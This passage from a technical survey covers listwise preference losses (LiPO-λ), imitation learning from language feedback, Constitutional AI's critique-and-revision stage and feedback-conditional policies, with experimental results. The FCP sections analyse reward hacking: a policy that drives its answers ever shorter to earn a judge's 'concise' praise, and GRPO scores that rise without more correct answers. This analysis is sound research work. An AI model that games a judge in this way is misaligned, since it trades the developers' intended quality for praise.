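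A list can also enter the loss whole. The Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(y₁ above y₂ above … above y_K | x) = ∏ₖ exp r(x, yₖ) / Σ_{j≥k} exp r(x, yⱼ).

The DPO derivation also works for ranked answers. Z(x) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels again.

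Other extensions look listwise but are closer to pairwise. *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025) multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the preferred answer beats each rejected one, as if the comparisons were independent. With three equally good answers, this gives the first a ¼ chance (½ × ½) of beating both others, but the correct chance is ⅓. The method also ignores any order among the rejected answers. The loss may still work well in recommendation, where a user picks one item and gives no opinion on the rest.

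*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares these options systematically, drawing on decades of search-engine research on ranking lists. It treats the prompt as the query, the answers as documents and the implicit rewards as relevance scores. The paper mainly criticizes existing losses for using only the order of the answers. With these losses, a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 has the same effect on training as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order in the second list is close to arbitrary.

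Their own loss, LiPO-λ, starts from the DPO loss on every pair and multiplies each pair by a weight:

weight = |2^ψᵢ − 2^ψⱼ| · |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|.

Here ψ is an answer's quality label and τ is its current position in the list when sorted by the policy's implicit rewards. The first factor grows with the difference in quality. For the top two answers, it is 0.57 in the first of the lists above and 0.01 in the second, so it weights the near-tie about 58 times less. GRPO's normalization instead amplifies small differences to full strength. The second factor gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, so confusing first and second place counts about five times as much as confusing third and fourth.

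Pairwise losses can give the best few answers nearly equal scores, depending on which answers are paired. One argument for list losses is that the policy then doesn't learn which of these answers is best. If the data pair good answers only with bad ones, the scores of two good answers can rise together without the two ever being compared. But if the data include every pair from a strictly ranked list of four, and all scores start equal, the first updates push the scores by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 units, so the top two separate as fast as any other neighbours. If a judge can hardly tell the top answers apart, nearly equal scores are correct. Liu and colleagues make a different objection, and their first factor is designed to let near-ties remain.

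In the experiments, a reward model with 11 billion parameters compared all pairs among eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's label was its average chance of winning. The policy had 770 million parameters. Its win rate against the reference texts was measured twice, once with the same reward model and once with PaLM 2, a separate language model.

| Loss | Summaries, labelling model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
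|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| DPO on whole lists (Plackett-Luce) | 88.3% | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than training on pairs, so a list loss is not an advantage in itself. LiPO-λ did better, but on summaries the difference was only 1.2 points under the independent judge, and each score had a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point. The labelling model's percentages are less trustworthy, because the policy was trained on that model's judgements and Liu and colleagues also used it to select the best checkpoint of each run.

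Most methods did better with longer lists than with single pairs, but only LiPO-λ improved reliably as the lists grew. The labels worked better as weights on comparisons than as targets for the implicit rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained the implicit rewards to equal the labels, PaLM 2's win rate on summaries fell to 39.9%.

Human raters compared answers from all three methods side by side. For summarization, they chose LiPO-λ's answer in 40% of cases, pairwise DPO's in 19% and the Plackett-Luce version's in 16%. LiPO-λ's lead was smaller for dialogue, at 27% against 20% for each of the others. Liu and colleagues also tried a data set in which people had ranked three answers without scoring them, so the quality labels were evenly spaced on every prompt and did not show which answers were nearly tied. LiPO-λ still came first, with 27.1% against 25.5% for pairwise DPO, but the validation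 set had only 155 prompts, so the lead amounts to two or three answers.

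## Training on answers revised after a critique (imitation learning from language feedback)

A ranking shows which answer is better, but not what is wrong with the best one or how to fix it. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) gets this information from written critiques. A person critiques a model's answer, a model rewrites the answer accordingly, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to give the rewritten answer directly. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2022) introduced the procedure with 100 critiques, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) named it ILF and tested it with 5,000. Before ILF, researchers had used written feedback on model outputs mostly to rank candidate answers, not to produce new ones.

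### The loop

One round has five steps:

1. The policy writes an answer x₀ to a prompt c.
2. A person writes a critique f of that answer.
3. A refinement model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and samples several refinements.
4. A selection function scores the refinements and keeps the best one, x₁.
5. Fine-tuning raises log π(x₁|c), the log-probability of that refinement given the prompt alone.

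The next round starts from the fine-tuned policy. The policy's input in step 5 includes neither the first answer nor the critique, so it doesn't need critiques after training. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) classifies the method as feedback-based imitation learning (supervised training on outputs marked as good), not reinforcement learning.

In the main experiments, models summarized Reddit posts in at most 48 tokens. One of OpenAI's instruction-following models wrote the first summaries and the refinements. OpenAI did not let outsiders fine-tune those models at the time, so the researchers trained the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the results. GPT-3 therefore learned partly from a more capable model's writing, and a fair test of the critiques has to separate their effect from this benefit.

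### The score inside the loop

In 2022 the selection function converted the critique and each of 20 refinements into embeddings, vectors that lie close together for texts of similar meaning, and kept the refinement closest to the critique. This suits a critique like "mention that she had already apologized", which resembles the missing text, but not one like "too vague", which resembles no good summary. When 31 hired annotators replaced the researchers as critics, human raters preferred the function's choice to a randomly chosen refinement 48.3% of the time, which is no better than chance.

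Scheurer and colleagues then used a language model as the judge. They asked it whether the new text incorporated the feedback and computed

R = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

from the probabilities of the two replies. Averaging R over five wordings of the question gave a win rate of 56.0% against random selection, with a standard error of 3 points. So ILF does contain a scalar reward, but the number only decides which text the policy imitates and has no place in the loss.

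This judge was weak, given that picking the longest of the five refinements won 65.0% of the time. Choosing by length probably worked because 77% of the critiques were about missing content and the first summaries averaged 29 tokens, compared with 41 for the annotators' own.

### The argument that ILF is Bayesian inference

Scheurer and colleagues justify the loop as a form of Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution in the light of evidence. Let I = 1 mean that an answer is good. The aim is to raise the probability that the policy's answer to a prompt is good, and for any distribution q over answers,

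log p(I = 1|c) ≥ Σ q(x₁|c) · log [π(x₁|c) · p(I = 1|c, x₁) / q(x₁|c)].

The two sides are equal when q is the posterior, the distribution of the policy's answers given that they are good. Expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm, raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps. It first improves q while holding the policy fixed, then fits the policy to samples from q, which is ordinary supervised learning. In ILF, steps 1 to 4 of the loop supply the improved q:

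q(x₁|c) ∝ E[π_old(x₁|c, x₀, f) · exp(R(c, x₀, f, x₁)/β)],

where π_old is the policy from the previous round and the average runs over first answers and critiques.

This has nearly the same form as the optimal policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which takes the reference policy as its prior and reweights it by the exponential of the reward. In ILF, the prior is the distribution of refinements that the model writes after reading a critique. Good critiques move this prior towards good answers before any scoring, so a rough score may be enough. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring refinement, which is why step 4 selects only one.

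The derivation assumes, among other strong assumptions, that critiques are informative enough to make refinements better than first answers, which the experiments have to show. A second derivation in the same paper starts from a target distribution proportional to the exponential of the reward and corrects for sampling from q by dividing each sample's weight by q(x₁). Nobody can compute that probability, so Scheurer and colleagues treat it as constant. This can't be literally true, because the probabilities of different texts can differ by many orders of magnitude. Without the correction, the procedure approximates q multiplied by the exponential of the score, which is the Bayesian form above.

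The two methods also measure distance from their targets in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ target), which penalizes a policy for giving answers that are rare under the target, while ILF minimizes KL(target ‖ π), which penalizes a policy for missing answers that are common there. Scheurer and colleagues argue that ILF therefore learns a varied set of good answers instead of a single best policy. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also aims at a distribution, and ILF loses much of its target's variety by keeping only one refinement per prompt. The summarization experiments compared quality and did not test the claim about variety.

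### How well models use a critique

The method fails if the refinement model can't follow the critique. To test this ability separately, Scheurer and colleagues generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked models to remove up to three specific ones and leave the rest unchanged. InstructGPT produced exactly the right sentence 1.6% of the time at its smallest size, about 350 million parameters, and 35.6% of the time at 175 billion. The original GPT-3 scored 1.0% and 38.5% at the same sizes, so instruction training didn't help. No model with 7 billion parameters or fewer reached 9%.

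Human raters compared several kinds of rewritten summaries with the model's first summary and checked whether each rewrite addressed the most important point of the critique.

| Text | Preferred to the first summary | Deals with the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with a critique, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with a critique, best of five by R | 69.1% | 57.4% |
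| Summary written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Asking the model to try again without a critique accounts for about half of the gain above 50%. The critique adds 4.5 points, and selection adds another 5.2. Even after selection, more than two in five refinements leave the main flaw in place, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them as fully as the successful ones.

### Summaries after training

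In the 2022 experiment, GPT-3 was fine-tuned on refinements from only 100 critiques. Raters then preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it was fine-tuned on the uncorrected first summaries. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points because the test used 100 posts. The researchers wrote the critiques and judged the summaries themselves.

The larger study used independent annotators, 698 test posts and better human summaries, which raters preferred to the Reddit ones 72% of the time. With 100 critiques, ILF won 19.6% of comparisons with the human summaries, the same as training on first summaries. The instruction-following model won 22.5% without further training, although ILF had beaten it in 2022. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the more varied critiques explain the weaker result, but the selection function, prompts and training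 settings had also changed.

Performance rose steadily with more data. With 5,000 examples, two separate rounds of human evaluation gave these win rates against human summaries, with standard errors just under 2 points:

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% | |
| GPT-3 trained on first summaries | 27.3% | |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
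| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Instruction-following model, best of 64 by reward model | | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 by reward model | | 50.8% |

ILF beat training on human summaries by 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms training on human summaries, but it is safer to say that the two did about equally well. Even that is surprising, because the human summaries were clearly better than the refinements. The likely reason is that the refinements were easier to imitate, since GPT-3 already gave them a higher probability. Training the model to write the critique and then the refinement lowered the win rate to 26.1%.

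The reward model in the last two rows learned from comparisons between pairs of summaries. Using it to choose the best of 64 summaries improved results far more than ILF alone, and combining the two methods worked best. Critiques and comparisons thus seem to provide partly different information. But the best system in the study relies heavily on a scalar reward and must generate 64 summaries for each one it delivers.

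Annotators needed about 62 seconds for a comparison, 183 for a critique and 196 for an ideal summary. On texts this short, writing a critique takes almost as long as writing the answer. Critiques should save more time where finding a fault is much easier than fixing it.

### Code, where tests can select the refinements

In programming, unit tests can check the revised answers. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied imitation learning from language feedback to MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks, using the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen-Mono. Annotators wrote critiques only for tasks on which all 30 of the model's attempts had failed. They had to explain what was wrong and how to fix it without giving the corrected line of code.

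CodeGen-Mono repaired a program correctly in only 2.0% of attempts when given one worked example in the prompt. The rate fell to 0.4% when the critique came from another task, so the model did use the critiques a little. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 44 human-written repairs, and its success rate rose to 19% on new tasks. A small amount of training can therefore make up for some of the disadvantage of a smaller model, so the size threshold in the word-removal test is not a fixed limit. Repairs still succeeded less often when a critique covered more bugs.

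The fine-tuned copy produced at least one correct refinement for 78 of 128 tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a fresh CodeGen-Mono on one correct program for each of these 78 tasks and tested it on 100 other tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes all tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
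| Reference solutions from MBPP | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's refinements after its own critiques | 25% | 59% |
| Human-written refinements | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |

The training programs were correct in every row, so correctness alone doesn't explain the differences. Chen and colleagues point out that CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability to some reference solutions, while the refinements stayed close to programs it would generate. The refinements also fix mistakes the model actually makes. The 3-point lead over human-written refinements is too small to mean much on 100 tasks, but the 14-point lead over the reference solutions is substantial.

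InstructGPT's critiques were worse than the human ones. In a sample of 50, 14% identified no errors in programs that had failed their tests, and 8% were irrelevant. Even with InstructGPT critiques for up to 200 tasks, results fell short of ILF's. Chen and colleagues count 122 human critiques used for their result, 44 for the refinement model and 78 for the final one. This count excludes the 50 critiques that annotators wrote but that led to no correct program.

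### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had the model, rather than people, critique its answers. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without people labelling harmful answers. Human guidance on harm came from about ten written principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples.

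An assistant trained only to be helpful first answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then critiques each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. In one example, it recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, notes that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and then rewrites the answer to advise against it. The assistant repeats the critique and revision several times, with a newly drawn principle each time, and a pretrained model is then fine-tuned on the final revisions by supervised learning. Revisions became less harmful with each round, and writing a critique first worked better than revising directly.

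This stage resembles ILF without human critics or a selection score. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the better answer in each pair according to a principle. A preference model learns to score answers from these choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning optimizes the policy against those scores. The helpful assistant used as the starting point had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human comparisons.

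Bai and colleagues use critiques mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Training on the revisions changes the model's typical answers in advance, so the reinforcement learning stage needs less exploration and is shorter. This could also limit over-optimization, since the policy has to change less while it is trained against the preference model. But they report that reinforcement learning significantly improved both performance and reliability, so they did not regard supervised training on revisions as sufficient.

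### Stability

Like DPO, ILF applies a supervised loss to fixed texts and needs no value model, so there is little reason to expect noisy updates. When several refinements are about equally good, it matters little which one the model learns to imitate.

Selecting refinements by score also applies little optimization pressure. Choosing the best of N samples shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.81 for the five refinements in ILF and 3.17 for best-of-64. Repeated rounds would give the policy more opportunity to exploit flaws in the judge.

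The drawback is a weaker learning signal. The unit tests in effect give a reward of 1 to programs that pass and 0 to programs that fail, with no baseline subtracted. Failing programs therefore contribute nothing to training, and the policy never learns to avoid them. In the code study, 39% of the tasks, presumably the harder ones, dropped out this way. In later experiments from 2026, imitating only correct refinements did worse than methods with a baseline. Summarization has the reverse problem, since every post yields a training example even when none of the five refinements incorporates the critique.

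None of the three ILF papers was designed to measure stability, and nobody repeated the main training runs with different seeds to measure how much quality varied. The standard errors on the summarization results reflect the limited number of test posts, not differences between training runs. For a win rate of 31.3% on 698 posts, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, almost exactly what Scheurer and colleagues report. Supervised training was also sensitive to its settings, as more than one pass over the human summaries led to overfitting.

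Scheurer and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved GPT-3 from the original model, because Gao and colleagues had linked greater distance to over-optimization. Training on refinements moved it furthest, with a KL divergence of 1.10, compared with 0.83 for first summaries and 0.55 for human summaries. They had expected refinements to change the model less than human summaries would. But greater distance does not by itself show over-optimization, and they did not track whether true quality fell while the selection score rose.

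The most direct evidence of instability comes from repeating the cycle of critique, revision and fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned over three successive rounds of 100 critiques each did no better than one fine-tuned in a single round with 300 critiques, winning 50.9% of direct comparisons. Fine-tuning the original GPT-3 on the pooled refinements from all three rounds won 55.6%. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that continued fine-tuning made the model forget what it had learned in earlier rounds. However, pooling didn't help after two rounds, and the training settings differed between runs, so the cause remains uncertain.

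## Conditioning the model on the critique (the feedback-conditional policy)

Imitation learning from language feedback uses a critique to obtain a better answer, then trains on that answer without the critique. The feedback-conditional policy (FCP) of Luo and colleagues trains on both the critique and the original answer. During training, the critique comes before the prompt, and the model learns to write the answer that received it, whether good or bad. To get a good answer from the trained model, a user puts a favourable critique before the question, such as "correct, clear and concise".

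The idea comes from image generators, which can draw a banana surfing after training on captions about bananas on tables and men on surfboards. Luo and colleagues hope that a language model can combine critiques in the same way. It might learn to write a correct and fast answer from answers called "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong", even if the training data contain few answers that are both correct and fast.

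### Earlier methods that condition on feedback

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, turned human ratings into words. Each training text contains a question, then the worse answer labeled "Bad", then the better answer labeled "Good". The loss covers only the answers. After training, users prompt the model with "Good". Since the two answers are often similar, the model could reduce its loss by copying the first into the second. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens.

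Seventy-five hired raters compared summaries. They preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO in 45.3% of comparisons and PPO in 30.8%, with ties in the rest. A simpler baseline, conditional supervised fine-tuning, puts the feedback before a single answer. Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to this baseline in 42.3% of comparisons and the baseline in 29.6%. The feedback-conditional policy (FCP) has the same form as the baseline but uses free-form critiques instead of fixed labels.

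*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) borrowed hindsight relabelling from reinforcement learning. When an agent misses its goal, relabelling replaces the goal with what the agent achieved, so a failure at one task becomes a correct example of another. FCP similarly treats a bad answer as a correct example of an answer that deserves a bad critique.

### The offline stage and its target

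In the offline stage, the reference policy answers each prompt x, and a feedback provider writes a critique f of each answer y. Training then uses ordinary supervised learning to maximize log π(y|x, f), the log-probability of the answer given the prompt and the critique. A pair of new marker tokens around the critique separates it from the prompt.

Let p(f|x, y) be the probability that the feedback provider writes critique f about answer y. The pair (y, f) then occurs with probability π_ref(y|x) · p(f|x, y), and Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the answers that lie behind a given critique:

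P(y|x, f) = π_ref(y|x) · p(f|x, y) / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) · p(f|x, y′).

When f is praise, this target is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its chance of earning that praise. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the feedback provider either praises or condemns each one:

| Answer | Reference policy | Chance of praise | Target given praise | Target given condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
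| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

For answer A under praise, the calculation is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.10 + 0.09) = 0.27. Conditioning on praise roughly doubles the chance that the policy's answer is praised, from 26% to 53%. But A, the weakest answer, still appears more than a quarter of the time because the reference policy assigns it such a high probability.

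The target also exactly solves the KL-regularized objective when the reward is log p(f|x, y) and β is 1, since the exponential of that reward is p(f|x, y). The theory behind FCP therefore still contains a scalar reward, but training never has to compute it.

Maximizing that objective directly would require its value. It amounts to minimizing KL(π ‖ P), called the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own answers and needs log p(f|x, y) for each of them. A person who writes "nice, but a bit long" can't say how probable those exact words were. Luo and colleagues therefore minimize the forward divergence, which averages over the target's answers:

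KL(P ‖ π) = constant − E_P[log π(y|x, f)].

If we weight each critique by how often it occurs, the expectation is over the pairs of answers and critiques that the reference policy and the feedback provider produce. Minimizing the divergence then becomes maximum likelihood training on samples of these pairs. We don't need to sort the critiques into good and bad, because each one trains the model's behaviour when conditioned on that critique.

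With this divergence, as in ILF, a policy that can't match the target exactly tends to spread its probability over everything the target covers, including mediocre answers. Also, the training data determine the target only for critiques the feedback provider might write, so performance under any other praise depends on how well the model generalizes.

### The online stage

Online training starts from the offline model and repeats four steps:

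1. Draw a favourable critique from a pool of praise collected in the offline stage.
2. Let the policy answer a prompt with this critique in front of it.
3. Obtain a fresh critique of the answer.
4. Train the policy on the answer, with the fresh critique in place of the requested one.

If the policy is conditioned on praise but its answer receives the critique "wrong and confused", the answer becomes a training example for that critique. The policy's behaviour when conditioned on praise therefore changes mainly through answers that received praise.

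The formula for the target also shows what repeated rounds do. Assume a single fixed praise and a policy that fits its target exactly each time. The answers in the next round then come from the reweighted policy, and the new target multiplies each by its chance of praise once more. After t online rounds, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · p(praise|x, y)^(t+1),

which is the solution of the KL-regularized objective with β = 1/(t+1). In the example, the best answer, C, rises from 0.35 to 0.59 after one round and 0.74 after two, while A falls to 0.05 and then 0.01. Real training takes only a few gradient steps per round, so the change is slower. But each round still weakens the tie to the reference policy, and the online loss has no KL penalty to hold the policy back.

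### The experiment and its main results

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-base, a 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training, on mathematics problems and, in a separate run, on questions from many fields. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, provided the feedback. In a single reply, it wrote a remark in the style of an ordinary user, a short professional review and a score from 0 to 10. FCP used the reviews, and GRPO used the scores. This design is a strength because both methods learn from the same judge, so the comparison mostly tests the form of the judgement.

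The other baseline was rejection sampling fine-tuning, which imitates only correct answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics (five benchmarks) | General reasoning (three benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
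| FCP, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

FCP and the best scalar method are practically tied, at 38.7% against 38.4% in mathematics and 47.8% against 47.5% in general reasoning. FCP scored 5.0 points higher than GRPO on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, and 5.8 points lower on the 2025 AIME. A single AIME question is worth 0.67 points in the five-benchmark mathematics average, more than twice FCP's lead. Luo and colleagues evaluated each model with four random seeds, but this measures only variation in testing. The paper does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

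A tie is still notable for a method whose loss contains no reward, particularly in mathematics, where reinforcement learning has been especially successful. However, GRPO used GPT-5-nano's graded scores as rewards instead of the usual choice in mathematics, a program that checks the final answer. GRPO's normalization can amplify small, noisy differences between graded scores, so GRPO may have performed below its best here.

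Nearly all of FCP's improvement in mathematics came from the online stage, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that was due to critiques. If the only possible critiques were "good" and "bad", FCP would be the same as rejection sampling, except that the policy conditioned on "good" would share parameters with the policy conditioned on "bad". The natural control is therefore rejection sampling repeated online with fresh answers, but the paper tests rejection sampling only offline.

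### What happens when the requested critique changes

To test whether the model had learned to use the critique, Luo and colleagues conditioned it on four different critiques on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

| Requested critique, abridged | Accuracy | Answers with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear, concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
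| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent, incomplete, unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model, scored between 76% and 78% whichever critique it received, so the effect comes from FCP training. The FCP-trained model's accuracy under praise was also higher than the untrained model's 63.8%. Luo and colleagues conclude that training on bad answers does not harm the best performance, as long as they are paired with negative critiques.

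The table also shows that the trained model was right only 54% to 69% of the time under the first three critiques, and for two of them it did worse than the untrained model. A policy that matched the target exactly would be right almost every time, at least on problems that the reference policy sometimes solves. This is because GPT-5-nano could see the correct final answer when it wrote the reviews, so it should seldom have called a wrong answer correct. The trained model can add code on request because code is easy to recognize and produce, but it can't make an answer correct merely because the prompt calls for a correct one. It has to choose each token before the feedback provider can judge the finished answer.

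Sensitivity to critiques also carries a risk. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups FCP with methods that keep the full critique as an input, and warns that such models may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. In FCP the critique describes the answer the model is about to write, not an earlier attempt, so anyone who can edit that part of the prompt can also make the answers bad, as the fall to 17.1% illustrates.

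### Evidence that training was stable

The main evidence for stability is about over-optimization. FCP and GRPO both reached their peak accuracy within 30 online steps, and the scores GPT-5-nano gave them rose sharply at first. Later, FCP's scores stayed below GRPO's, although its accuracy was about the same. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP avoids the reward hacking often seen in methods that optimize a score.

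The gap shows that GRPO gained points from the judge that did not correspond to more correct answers, but this isn't necessarily reward hacking. The judge, GPT-5-nano, also graded rigour, completeness and clarity, and GRPO's answers may have become clearer, which an accuracy benchmark doesn't measure. GRPO also ended with about the same accuracy as FCP, so the experiment doesn't clearly show over-optimization in either method. An independent judge of the written solutions could have shown whether GRPO was reward hacking.

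The way FCP weights its examples is a better argument for stable updates. It gives every sampled answer the same weight, which Luo and colleagues describe as a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1. A difference of a hundredth of a point in a judge's score therefore can't swing an update, as it can under GRPO. The drawback is that training never directly makes an answer less likely. If every answer to a hard question fails, training still changes the model, but mostly how it responds when conditioned on unfavourable critiques, which users don't request.

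### Length collapse and sensitivity to settings

The clearest instability came from critiques about length. When the pool of praise included remarks such as "concise", answers steadily shortened during online training and the loss became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the policy generates short answers when conditioned on such praise, GPT-5-nano labels them concise, and training on them makes the next answers shorter. After they removed length-related critiques from the pool, answers grew longer, as they usually do in GRPO training on mathematics.

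This loop follows from the formula for repeated rounds. Suppose a short and a long answer are equally correct, but the reviewer calls the short one concise 80% of the time and the long one 40%. When the model is conditioned on that praise, each exact round doubles the odds of the short answer relative to the long one. Nothing in the online loss counteracts this, even when the answers become too short to contain the necessary reasoning.

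This weakens the claim that FCP avoids reward hacking. The policy still learned to produce more and more of something that reliably earns praise, at the expense of what the developers wanted, even though the feedback was a sentence instead of a score. Written feedback did make the cause easier to find and remove, because developers can see the word "concise" in a critique but can't tell from a score of 8 how much brevity contributed to it. However, they have to recognize each such trait before they can filter it out, and a reviewer's preference for confident phrasing, for example, might never appear in the critiques.

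FCP was also sensitive to ordinary training settings. Luo and colleagues ran an ablation study in which they changed one setting at a time. The default configuration in that study scored 35.3% in mathematics, 3.1 points below GRPO.

| Change from the default | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.3% |
| 2,048 prompts per round instead of 512, with four updates instead of one | 38.7% |
| Training batch of 256 | 37.7% |
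| Loss corrected for length bias | 36.0% |
| Different problems in the online stage | 34.3% |
| A different requested critique for each answer to the same prompt | 34.1% |
| User-style remarks instead of reviews | 32.8% |

The headline figure of 38.7% is the best of these results, which span 5.9 points, about twenty times FCP's lead over GRPO. Some of the differences may be chance, because the paper reports only one result for each configuration. It also reports no matching set of variations for GRPO. FCP has not been shown to improve on the second sign of stability, little spread across seeds and settings.

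The larger rounds also need many critiques: 8,192 for four answers to each of 2,048 prompts. Annotators in the summarization study of Scheurer and colleagues took about three minutes per critique, so at their pace one round would take more than 400 hours of work. In practice, the critiques therefore have to come from a model or from users who write them anyway.

### Where scores and answer checking remain

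Luo and colleagues say their method works "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". This is true of the loss but not of the experiment as a whole.

In the offline stage, the base model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers dropped every problem whose answers were all right or all wrong, then drew one correct and one incorrect answer from each remaining problem for GPT-5-nano to review. This selection requires a way to check answers, and it changes the distribution the model is trained to match. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and the reviewer praises 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Conditioning on praise would then give a correct answer 56% of the time if the training data kept the base model's mix of correct and incorrect answers, but 90% of the time if the mix were even. Selecting by correctness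 can therefore produce much of the improvement that the theory attributes to critiques.

Scores also determined which critiques entered the pool of praise. GPT-5-nano rated each review from 0 to 10, and the policy was conditioned on the favourable ones during online training and in the final tests. A developer could instead choose a few favourable phrases by hand, so this use of scores is easier to avoid than the selection of answers. Both selections happen outside the loss, but they still rely on correctness labels and scores.

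The reviews contained little of the detail that motivates learning from text. The prompt restricted GPT-5-nano to describing an answer with adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where it went wrong or how to improve it. A typical review described the answer as correct but long and incomplete. This gives more information than a single score because it separates correctness from style, but it resembles a short list of ratings in words. The experiment shows that a model can learn from such ratings, but it doesn't test whether a detailed diagnosis, such as the location of a faulty step, would help FCP.

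The user-style remarks were simulated too. The model trained on them scored 32.8%, 5.8 points above the untrained model, which suggests that vague feedback that is easy to collect may be useful. But GPT-5-nano's prompt for writing the remarks included the correct final answer. Although it was instructed to react only to the model's answer, the satisfaction or confusion in its remarks may have revealed whether that answer was right. Real users often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so their remarks are probably less reliable.

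### Why critique fine-tuning failed on the same reviews

Critique fine-tuning trains the model to predict the critique from the question and the answer, by maximizing log π(f|x, y). This is the reverse of FCP, which predicts the answer from the question and the critique. The trained model then answers questions as usual, and the hope is that learning to write critiques has made it better at solving problems.

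Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 detailed critiques by GPT-4o, which raised its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.4% to 48.6%. Training it to imitate answers that GPT-4o had verified raised the average to only 38.2%. When Luo and colleagues applied critique fine-tuning to the same base model using their own short reviews, its score on their five benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. The benchmarks differ, so only the directions of change are comparable.

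Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to the coarse feedback, which is plausible. A detailed critique contains mathematical reasoning, so a model practises reasoning by learning to write one. A review made of one to three sentences of adjectives contains no mathematics, so a model trained to write such reviews practises giving brief verdicts on solutions. In FCP, the review is only an input and the model still has to predict a complete solution, so it continues to practise mathematics however vague the review is.

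The critic's strength seems to matter less than the detail of its critiques. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the critic, a related model specialized in mathematics reached 52.0% instead of 57.1%, well above the 40.4% from imitating verified answers. They also found that training on shorter critiques beat ordinary fine-tuning, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the 9.1% score. That score is good evidence that critique fine-tuning is unsuitable for vague reviews, but it doesn't show that FCP is better when detailed critiques are available.

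### Related work in 2026

Other groups have cited FCP and developed related methods, but none seems to have replicated it independently. The closest opportunity was *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared several feedback methods on the same Qwen2.5-7B base model but did not include FCP. MulFeRL puts a critique in the model's context only when all the answers in a group fail, and updates the policy only after a checker has confirmed that some of the new answers are correct. The critique helps the model find better answers, but the model still learns from them through a right-or-wrong reward. MulFeRL averaged 46.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

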